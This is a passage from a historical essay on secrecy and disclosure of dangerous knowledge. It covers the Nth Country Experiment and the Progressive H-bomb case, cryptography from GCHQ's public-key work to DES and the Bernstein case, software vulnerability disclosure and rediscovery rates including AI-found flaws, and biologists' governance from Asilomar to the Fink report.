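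Even with those limits, the result weakens the idea that a secret design kept other countries from the bomb. The three physicists, who had no spies and no teacher, named two advantages over wartime Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of open literature on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. The United States had disclosed the first by bombing Hiroshima, and Groves testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off". The second came mostly from research with other purposes, which no country could have classified without crippling its own industry.

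### The *Progressive* case

The three physicists had thought they could not design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. In the late 1970s, the bomb's working principles were the best-guarded part of Restricted Data. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no clearance, set out to discover them from published material and interviews. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the result in 1979. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not make the country safe. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act.

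On 9 March the federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and on 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way. His opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), depended on what makes a fact public.

The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts. The government replied that some of the information had never appeared in print, and that the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, said in an affidavit that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article.

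Warren agreed with the government. He observed that an author needs expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to guess correctly, and he gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. Each fact may be harmless on its own, and most of the effort goes into choosing and connecting them.

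But Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb, which would need a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. He worried that it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by sparing it "blind alleys". To show how long experts can miss something simple, he cited the French fission researchers of 1939, whose equation had overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions. According to an article submitted to the court, no physicist noticed the omission for about a year. He also pointed out that twenty-six years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one. He thought a mistaken injunction would seriously harm press freedom, but that this harm could be repaired, while allowing publication by mistake might contribute to a nuclear war.

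The fact that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb is weak evidence for his view that secrecy was holding the others back, since most of them had no fission bomb and no industry to make one. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear test. The Livermore physicists, working from open sources, had predicted in December 1966 that it might do so within about a year.

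The defendants then discovered that the government had declassified two secret weapons reports by mistake and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them contained the essential ideas. Newspapers and magazines also began to print guesses about the secret. In June, Warren refused to lift the injunction. He ruled that an accidental release did not put a document in the public domain, and that the press reports were too vague and speculative to count as disclosure. He admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the library's copies.

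That September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter setting out similar ideas by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court had ruled by then, so the case did not settle whether the born secret rule can bind a private citizen who has never had access to secrets.

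The lawsuit created its own attention hazard. Morland's article had been one amateur's theory in a magazine with a modest circulation, but by suing, the government told the world that the theory deserved to be taken seriously. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, asks whether officials had leaked the secret themselves by trying to suppress it, and whether something that Morland could uncover had really been secret. It had probably been secret from most people, but not from anyone with the ability and patience to look for it, and a weapons programme would hire people like that.

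No country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the help of the article. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, which some experts dispute, and North Korea made the same claim in 2017. Both already had fission weapons and decades of work behind them. This fits Warren's remark about industry better than his fear of rapid proliferation, though the article may still have saved somebody time.

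### Could the bomb be uninvented?

The Nth Country Experiment and Morland's article both concern knowledge that can be written down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that this focus is mistaken. They concluded from the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with designers that designing weapons depends on tacit knowledge, including judgement about which approximations to trust and which small changes will matter. Younger designers acquire it from older ones, who review their proposals. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore claimed that the bomb could be uninvented, and they thought that even a ban on nuclear testing might gradually erode the skill.

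Frank had said something similar in his briefings on the Nth Country Experiment. He recalled that after the war many people believed in a secret that could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding.

Britain's experience partly supports the argument. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but after the 1946 Act cut off most cooperation, Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to build its own bomb, longer than the Manhattan Project had needed. If knowledge were the only obstacle, people who had helped to build the first bomb should have been much quicker. But Britain also had to build reactors and wait for them to make plutonium, so its slow progress does not show how much of the delay came from missing skills.

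The Nth Country Experiment is an objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. Three newcomers, isolated from the weapons designers in the building, produced a design that their hosts thought would work. If even a first design required a craft community, they should have failed. A defender of the argument can answer that the experiment left out the stages where craft matters most, such as shaping the materials and getting the parts to work together, and that the reviewers' doubts about the yield concerned judgement that comes with experience. Both points are fair, and they suggest that tacit knowledge matters less for a crude first design than for building it or improving it without tests.

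People can also take tacit knowledge with them when they move, and Collins found that it can become less necessary over time. The general skills in machining, electronics and reactor engineering that a weapons programme needs have spread with civilian industry since 1945. A world that gave up nuclear weapons would keep most of the trades its weapons designers relied on, though it would lose some of the designers' judgement.

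### Material as the main barrier

By the early 1960s, American intelligence analysts already doubted that a lack of knowledge would keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. Their estimates from 1957 to 1967, published by the National Security Archive (2005), describe nuclear know-how spreading around the world. In a 1963 estimate, they judged that a basic capability to make two weapons a year was relatively cheap. President Kennedy warned that year that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

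Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because many others that could have built them decided not to. State Department analysts once thought West Germany and even Sweden were likely to build them, according to a Wilson Center publication. The Livermore design had needed three physicists, but a government that wanted a bomb still had to obtain fissile material, which remained slow and expensive. In an appendix to the Livermore summary report, C. R. Henry named plutonium as the major expense of a small country's programme. He estimated that the reactor and processing plants would typically cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

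Material is also easier to control than knowledge. A country that gives away a kilogram of plutonium no longer has it, but it can give away a copy of a drawing and keep the original. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, seal it in a store and check later whether any is missing. Plants that produce it are large, need specialised parts and are difficult to hide for long. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on such checks. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors account for their nuclear material. The treaty revived part of the 1946 plan but left five countries with their weapons.

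Design secrecy may still add a delay on top of this, and the best evidence is what governments have done to get around it. In the late 1970s the CIA obtained information, which it later confirmed, that China had given Pakistan weapons design information. Pakistan had capable scientists, so this help would have been worth little if a reliable design were as easy to produce as the Nth Country Experiment might suggest. A country with a proven design knows that the weapon will work, which the Livermore physicists could not know about theirs. It may also be able to skip a test that would reveal its programme.

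Secrecy can also help keep fissile material hard to obtain. Restricted Data has always included methods of producing it, which can be as valuable as a bomb design. Pakistan's programme relied on plans for uranium enrichment machines that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. The plans saved Pakistan from having to invent the machines, though it still had to build them.

The case is even stronger for terrorists. A group that stole enough fissile material would skip the expensive part of the project. Design and assembly would remain, so success would depend far more on insight. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons design, said after the attacks of September 2001 that a terrorist group could certainly build a weapon if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Burr, who has spent years getting nuclear documents declassified, found it difficult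 to fault the government for withholding design information while al-Qaeda was seeking a bomb.

A delay of this kind is most useful when others can use the time, such as inspectors looking for a hidden plant or police looking for stolen uranium. A drawback is that nuclear secrecy has proved hard to reduce. In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a large amount of nuclear information under an Openness Initiative. Secrecy News (2021), reviewing Wellerstein's book, reports his assessment that her disclosures had limited lasting effect and that her successors behaved more like her predecessors than like her.

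Wellerstein advises scientists in other fields to think hard before copying the nuclear model, because controls "don't go away fast" and may not stop a technology from spreading. He allows that secrecy might suit information if others are unlikely to discover it independently, if it has much greater potential for harm than for good, and if somebody can effectively control it. Bomb design had much greater potential for harm, but the Livermore physicists and Morland cast doubt on the idea that others were unlikely to discover it. The government could tolerate independent discovery because anyone who worked out the design would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium.

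## 1970 to 2017: secrecy and disclosure in cryptography and software security

In cryptography, the science of codes, a new encryption method is a piece of mathematics that a reader can program on an ordinary computer. Once the method is known, a government has almost nothing left to guard, whereas a government that lost a bomb design could still guard its plutonium. Until the 1970s, governments had the most advanced work in cryptography nearly to themselves because they employed most of the people who could do it. In the United States, this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign messages and protects American ones. Its British counterpart was Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ).

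### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Older ciphers work only if the sender and receiver already share a secret key, so somebody has to deliver keys in advance. In 1969 James Ellis of GCHQ saw a way around this after reading a secret Bell Labs paper from the 1940s, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. The paper described a telephone line on which the receiver adds noise to hide the caller's words and then subtracts it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the sender needs no key because the receiver both adds and removes the noise. In 1970 Ellis showed that this kind of encryption was possible in principle, but Schneier calls his scheme thoroughly impractical.

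Ellis lacked a calculation that was easy to do and hard to undo, and his colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver picks two prime numbers, multiplies them and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. For example, with the primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The receiver, who knows the primes, can turn 18 back into 2 with two short calculations. An eavesdropper who sees only 35 and 18 must first factor 35. That is easy for 35, but nobody knows how to do it on ordinary computers when the primes have hundreds of digits.

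Two months later Williamson (1974) described another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. That same year Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, independently reached the basic idea, now called public-key cryptography. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea, with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published a close relative of Cocks's method, now known as RSA. Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, which GCHQ officially acknowledged only in 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ellis's idea had stayed secret for less than seven years, and each working method for less than four.

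### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

Another secret from the same years lasted much longer. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and published in full. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and the other designers had known by 1974 of a powerful attack on such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had built DES to resist it.

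DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with bits of the secret key and passes the result through eight lookup tables. The combining step, written ⊕, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Someone who tries to follow a single message soon gets lost, because unknown key bits, k, enter at every table. But if he follows two messages, a and b, and tracks only the places where they differ, the key cancels out:

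(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

For a given difference between two inputs, the tables produce some output differences more often than others. An attacker can chain the likely differences together to predict how two encrypted messages should differ. When a pair fits the prediction, the attacker learns something about the key.

IBM chose tables in which a given input difference produces any particular output difference at most a quarter of the time, and connected them so that a pattern of differences has to pass through many tables. A pattern that passed through twenty would hold about once in a trillion attempts. Even the best version of the attack needs the target's machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which makes it useless in practice.

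After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria secret. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and Coppersmith says the disclosure would have weakened America's lead over other countries. Outsiders noticed the omission, and many suspected that the NSA had put a hidden weakness, or trap door, into the tables.

According to the NSA's internal history, since partly declassified, the agency helped strengthen DES against every attack except trying all the keys, but also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. The key length was public, and critics attacked it from the start. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

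Other researchers came across differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to break a simple version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Shamir and his student Eli Biham began studying the technique that year. At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining it. This was an existence disclosure. Google made a more rigorous one in 2026, using a zero-knowledge proof of an attack on encryption. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon published papers too. In their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir report that Coppersmith told them of IBM's earlier work shortly before the book went to press, after 18 years of silence.

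### Why one secret lasted longer

Neither discovery needed special equipment, and the number of people searching does not explain the difference. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Wallerstein (1982) counted only a few dozen cryptography researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The field was even smaller in the mid-1970s, when outsiders reinvented public-key cryptography.

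A likelier reason is that GCHQ had answered a question that other people were already asking. Companies were connecting their computers, and anyone who wondered how strangers could exchange encrypted messages ran into the problem of delivering keys. By contrast, few people outside the agencies had reason to look for differential cryptanalysis. Academics learned to break ciphers by practising on them, and the most prominent public cipher had been designed to resist this attack. FEAL, published in 1987 by designers who did not know of the attack, was an easier target, and den Boer's result came within a year.

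IBM's silence may also have led its critics to look for a deliberate weakness when IBM was hiding a strength. Like Flerov, who noticed the missing physics papers, they had correctly inferred that somebody was hiding something.

Luck could account for some of the gap, and two cases are too few to rule that out. In the 1/(nr) model, if outsiders rediscovered secrets at a steady rate of one every six years, a secret would get out within three years 39% of the time and last more than fourteen years 10% of the time.

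The secrecy about differential cryptanalysis also did more for defenders. IBM used the knowledge to protect everyone who relied on DES, including people who had never heard of the attack. The designers of FEAL did not have this knowledge, so their users got a weaker cipher. That was an advantage for the NSA, which wanted to read foreign messages.

### The NSA tries to control publication

By 1977 the NSA expected academic cryptography to grow. Its officials feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. They also worried that a published insight could shorten the life of many American cipher machines at once, because the government used its equipment for decades and improved it in small steps.

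The National Security Agency (NSA) first tried to influence funding. In the spring of 1977 its representatives visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the academic work. The NSF agreed to send the agency cryptography proposals for comment but kept the right to fund whatever it liked. Reviewing proposals gave the agency little control, because they are written before the results are known. According to the NSA's own history, the agency had reviewed the application behind RSA and returned it without comment, because the wording was so general that nobody spotted the threat.

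That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers from his home address. He warned that papers at an upcoming symposium might break arms export laws, which covered cryptographic equipment and related technical information. The institute went ahead with the symposium, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal support. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. According to the agency's history, he had been promoting the same idea internally.

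The government had more direct power over patents. Under a 1951 law, it could order an inventor to keep an application secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office issued a secrecy order, warning Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. It did not give a reason, say how long the order would last or explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

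In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the opinion was internal and not binding. But it left the NSA with a weak legal basis for compelling secrecy, and by October its director, Bobby Inman, was seeking a dialogue with academics.

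In 1980, at Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but would not have to follow the advice of either the agency or the panel.

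Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step toward a compulsory one.

Accounts differ on how researchers responded. Pierce quotes a judgement that they had "all but officially ignored" the scheme, and reports that one scientist turned down an NSF grant because he feared the agency's control. But Wallerstein says that about 46 papers had gone through the procedure by 1982. That is a substantial share for a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. The NSA objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found the scheme still in operation, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect.

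The low number of objections suggests that the scheme did little harm but also kept little secret. It shared some of the features that had helped Breit's committee in 1940, including a small field and one competent reviewer, but it lacked a common enemy. Many cryptographers wanted strong encryption for banks and private citizens, and they saw the NSA as one of the parties it should keep out. The agency worried about a "blockbuster" paper that would already be at a journal, and perhaps with colleagues, before anybody at the NSA had read it.

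Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast encryption in software. In 1989, Xerox submitted it for review, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, one of whom passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### NSDD-189 and fundamental research

The dispute over cryptography was part of a wider argument about Soviet access to American science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but that little of it had come from universities or open scientific communication. Three years later President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which adopted that view as policy.

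The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research here means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control over federally funded work at a university or laboratory, the government must classify it. Agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify work before they award a grant, and to review their grants periodically. The policy ruled out an intermediate category of unclassified results that scientists could not freely publish.

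The Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone. A less enthusiastic commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole through which the administration was "once again shaking the reins of control". The directive does allow restrictions on unclassified research "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which included the export laws that Meyer had cited, the Atomic Energy Act and the law on secret patents. It also did not cover research that the government had not funded, and a later president could revoke it without asking Congress.

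Classification also handles surprises poorly. An agency can decide in advance to classify a project on warhead design, but RSA had not been recognised in a grant proposal. When an unexpected result appears, the agency must either classify it late or leave it unclassified, and by then the author may have told colleagues.

### What the Bernstein case decided

The export laws were challenged in court in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle that could turn a hash function, a common type of program that the rules did not restrict, into a cipher, which they classed as a munition. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, he submitted the program and papers explaining it to the State Department in June 1992. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

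In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had the source code of several ciphers printed in the back, but refused permission to export a computer disk containing the same code. Anyone abroad could buy the book and type the code in. The officials were in effect treating ease of copying as the hazard, although the disk would have saved a competent programmer no more than a few days.

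The trial court accepted that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication, because officials had "boundless discretion" and applicants lacked safeguards such as prompt decisions and judicial review, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The panel's reasoning was narrow, and the judges stressed that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes.

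The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September the full court voted to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug's order (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules on publicly available encryption code, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the case ended in 2003 without a higher court deciding the question.

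Mark and Scher therefore treat the decision as persuasive at most. Like the *Progressive* case, Bernstein's ended when events outside the courtroom overtook it. Courts have never settled whether the government may require a licence for dangerous ideas in general, and the panel's objections would still allow a licensing scheme with clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. In practice Bernstein got much of what he wanted, and companies gained even more because they could now sell strong encryption abroad.

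### Flaws that somebody can fix

The NSA wanted secrecy about cryptography partly so it could keep reading other people's messages. Researchers who found flaws in commercial software faced a different choice, because the maker could fix the flaws. In 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of machines on the early internet, the US government funded CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to collect reports of flaws and pass them to the makers. CERT kept the details private until a fix was ready, and some makers took a very long time to produce one.

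Impatient researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything they knew about a flaw, sometimes including working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993. They argued that criminals might already know of the flaw, that users had a right to protect themselves, and that companies ignored problems until the public heard about them. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, replied in an essay titled *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He blamed researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws, saying they had helped the people who wrote that year's worms.

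Both sides could cite the Code Red worm. In June 2001 a security company described a flaw in Microsoft's web server on the same day that Microsoft released a patch for it. A month later the worm used the flaw to infect about 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours. The company had told Microsoft first, as Culp would have wanted, but many administrators had not installed the patch.

Later studies found evidence for both positions. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared flaws that had become public with flaws that had not. Disclosure raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. But Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that had begun before a flaw was public. A few people had been using these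 attacks carefully, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, anybody could use them, and the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

Coordinated disclosure aims to get flaws fixed without first giving attackers the details. The finder tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details. In 2000 CERT adopted a default of 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk for the sake of a rule, and Project Zero soon added a 14-day grace period for makers that were about to release a patch. Of the flaws Project Zero had reported by mid-2019, makers fixed about 96% before the deadline.

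Project Zero was reluctant to make exceptions to its deadline because a maker that expects an extension has less reason to hurry. A firm deadline also simplifies the finder's decision, because he does not have to weigh the dangers of each flaw against the maker's excuses.

A published bomb design stays useful to anyone who has the material, because the physics of fission can't be changed, but a software flaw stops mattering on each machine once its owner installs a fix. Telling the maker about a flaw therefore helps protect users, while keeping quiet leaves them all exposed to the next person who finds it. However, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, so the most dangerous period may begin when the patch comes out.

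Telling a manufacturer about a flaw before publishing it works less well when repairs are slow. In 2012 three academics found weaknesses in a chip that prevented thieves from starting many models of car. They told the chip's maker nine months before they planned to publish, but the chips already in cars could not be fixed by a download. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to block the paper. The researchers published it two years later with one sentence removed. A 90-day deadline would have achieved little, because most of the affected cars would stay on the road for years.

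### How often do others find the same flaw?

Governments also collect software flaws and keep some of them for spying. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools stolen from the NSA, one of which used a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly kept for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier. In May the WannaCry worm used the flaw to cripple computers around the world, including those of many British hospitals. The case for keeping such flaws secret depends not only on the risk of theft but also on how often others find the same flaws independently. If rivals rarely do, a government gives up little security by staying silent. Two studies published that year tried to measure the rate of rediscovery.

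For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained records of just over 200 software flaws that a private group had found and turned into working attacks between 2002 and 2016, and checked which had since become public. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed less than 1% of the flaws within 90 days and about 5.7% within a year.

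For *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in open-source software, including the Firefox and Chrome browsers and the Android operating system. They counted how often more than one person had reported the same flaw, and estimated that 15% to 20% of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

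| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | About 200, from one private group | More than 4,300, from public records |
| Counted as rediscovery | Somebody else made the flaw public | A second person reported the same flaw |
| Found again within a year | About 5.7% | 15% to 20% |
| Found again within 90 days | Under 1% | About 20% (Android only) |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of flaws. The private group's members were highly skilled and kept only flaws they could turn into reliable attacks, and those flaws were probably harder than average to find. Many researchers study browsers and phones, using similar automated tools and competing for the same cash rewards, so they tend to find the same flaws at about the same time.

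The studies also missed different events. Ablon and Bogart could not see a rediscovery if the second finder kept it secret, as a spy agency or criminal would, so their rate is probably too low. Herr and colleagues saw only flaws that people had chosen to report. Their records also miss any rediscovery that would have come later if a patch had not ended the search for the flaw.

Even within one dataset, the estimated rate depends on the method of counting. If Ablon and Bogart's flaws had faced a constant chance of exposure, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% became public in the first year, more than twice their stockpile figure of 5.7%. The lifetime starts when the group finds each flaw, whereas the stockpile figure covers whatever flaws the group holds at a given moment. The true rate for a flaw that a government might want to keep could plausibly lie anywhere between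 the two studies' figures, or above them. At 5.7% a year, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days while the maker prepares a fix carries little risk, but at the Android rate, one flaw in five would have a second finder before the deadline.

### AI systems and the 90-day deadline

Both studies describe a period when finding serious flaws took scarce human skill. By 2025, AI systems could do part of this work cheaply. In August of that year, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, and wrote patches for many of them. The average cost per task was about $152.

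When AI makes searching easier, more people look for flaws and each is more likely to find one, so the 2017 rediscovery rates are probably too low for any flaw that an AI system can find easily. Searches also become less independent, because people who run the same model on the same code are likely to get similar results. Rediscovery can also help defenders. In July 2025 Google reported that its AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Google said the maintainers fixed the flaw before the attackers could use it.

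These changes give reasons both to shorten disclosure deadlines and to lengthen them. Shorter deadlines make sense because flaws are rediscovered faster and because an AI system can quickly compare two versions of a program and work out what a patch repaired. Longer ones make sense because the people who must check each report and write the fix have become the bottleneck, especially in open-source projects that depend on volunteers. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving many worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Genuine reports were also arriving in larger batches that year, and a maintainer who receives a hundred at once may be unable to fix all the flaws within 90 days.

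Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline, but since July 2025 it has also announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls. It gives no technical details. The team wanted to warn companies that build on the product and are often slow to pass fixes on to their own customers. The announcement is also an existence disclosure, because anyone with a capable AI system can learn from it which product to search and how many weeks remain before the deadline.

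## 1974 to 2018: biologists decide what to publish

A biologist who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous cannot report it to a manufacturer and wait for a patch, because developing a vaccine and giving it to enough people usually takes far longer than fixing a program. But biologists first organised against a different danger, accidents in their own laboratories.

### Asilomar and the risk of accidents

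In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. In June 1971, Bob Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called Paul Berg at Stanford, who planned to put DNA from a virus called SV40 into the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some biologists feared it might cause cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg dismissed Pollack's worries during the call but abandoned the experiment a few months later.

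In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria resistance genes not already found in their species, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange. The letter also called for a meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference grounds in California in February 1975. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, its purpose was to manage the risk that researchers would unintentionally create harmful pathogens.

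The meeting led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to issue guidelines in 1976 on the physical containment and procedures that each kind of experiment needed. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that every institution with NIH funding must comply, and that private companies without it have done so voluntarily. They think the fears expressed at Asilomar were greatly overstated, and NIH relaxed some of the rules as biologists learned more. Researchers probably complied more readily because a careless experiment was most likely to infect people in their own laboratory.

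Containment can stop a microbe from escaping, but it can't stop a hostile reader from learning from the published paper. The organisers of the Asilomar conference knew this. In his opening remarks, the virologist David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled the subject out of discussion. One working group wanted the closing statement to call for a treaty against building genetically altered microbes for military use. Baltimore explained that the organisers left out the call for a treaty because some participants saw it as a question about the right of free inquiry. The final statement said only that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

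A treaty banning biological weapons already existed at the time of the Asilomar meeting and came into force a month later, but it had no provisions for verification. The Soviet Union signed it and used recombinant DNA to develop weapons anyway, in a programme that Cobb says began before the meeting.

### The Fink report

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The government said the culprit was most likely a microbiologist based in the United States who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how this raised doubts about the security of dangerous microbes and the trustworthiness of scientists. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register and guard certain pathogens and deny certain people access to them.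 Congress was treating pathogens somewhat like plutonium, although pathogens can multiply and many occur in nature.

The laws did not deal with published knowledge. A committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink did so in the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern", which experts should discuss before anyone carried them out or, failing that, before anyone published them in full. They were experiments that would:

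- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen escape detection
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

About 400 institutions already had biosafety committees under the NIH guidelines. Fink's committee wanted them to review such experiments at the planning stage and pass difficult cases up to NIH. For finished papers, it preferred to let scientists and journals judge what to publish. It endorsed NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research, and opposed creating a category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. Its members feared that vague restrictions would drive scientists away from research on defences against biological weapons, and thought this more dangerous than occasionally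 publishing a harmful result.

The committee also proposed a board of scientists and security experts to advise the government and, on request, journals. The Department of Health and Human Services set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in the summer of 2005, according to NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing*. That September the board reviewed two papers on reconstructing the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic and concluded that they should be published openly.

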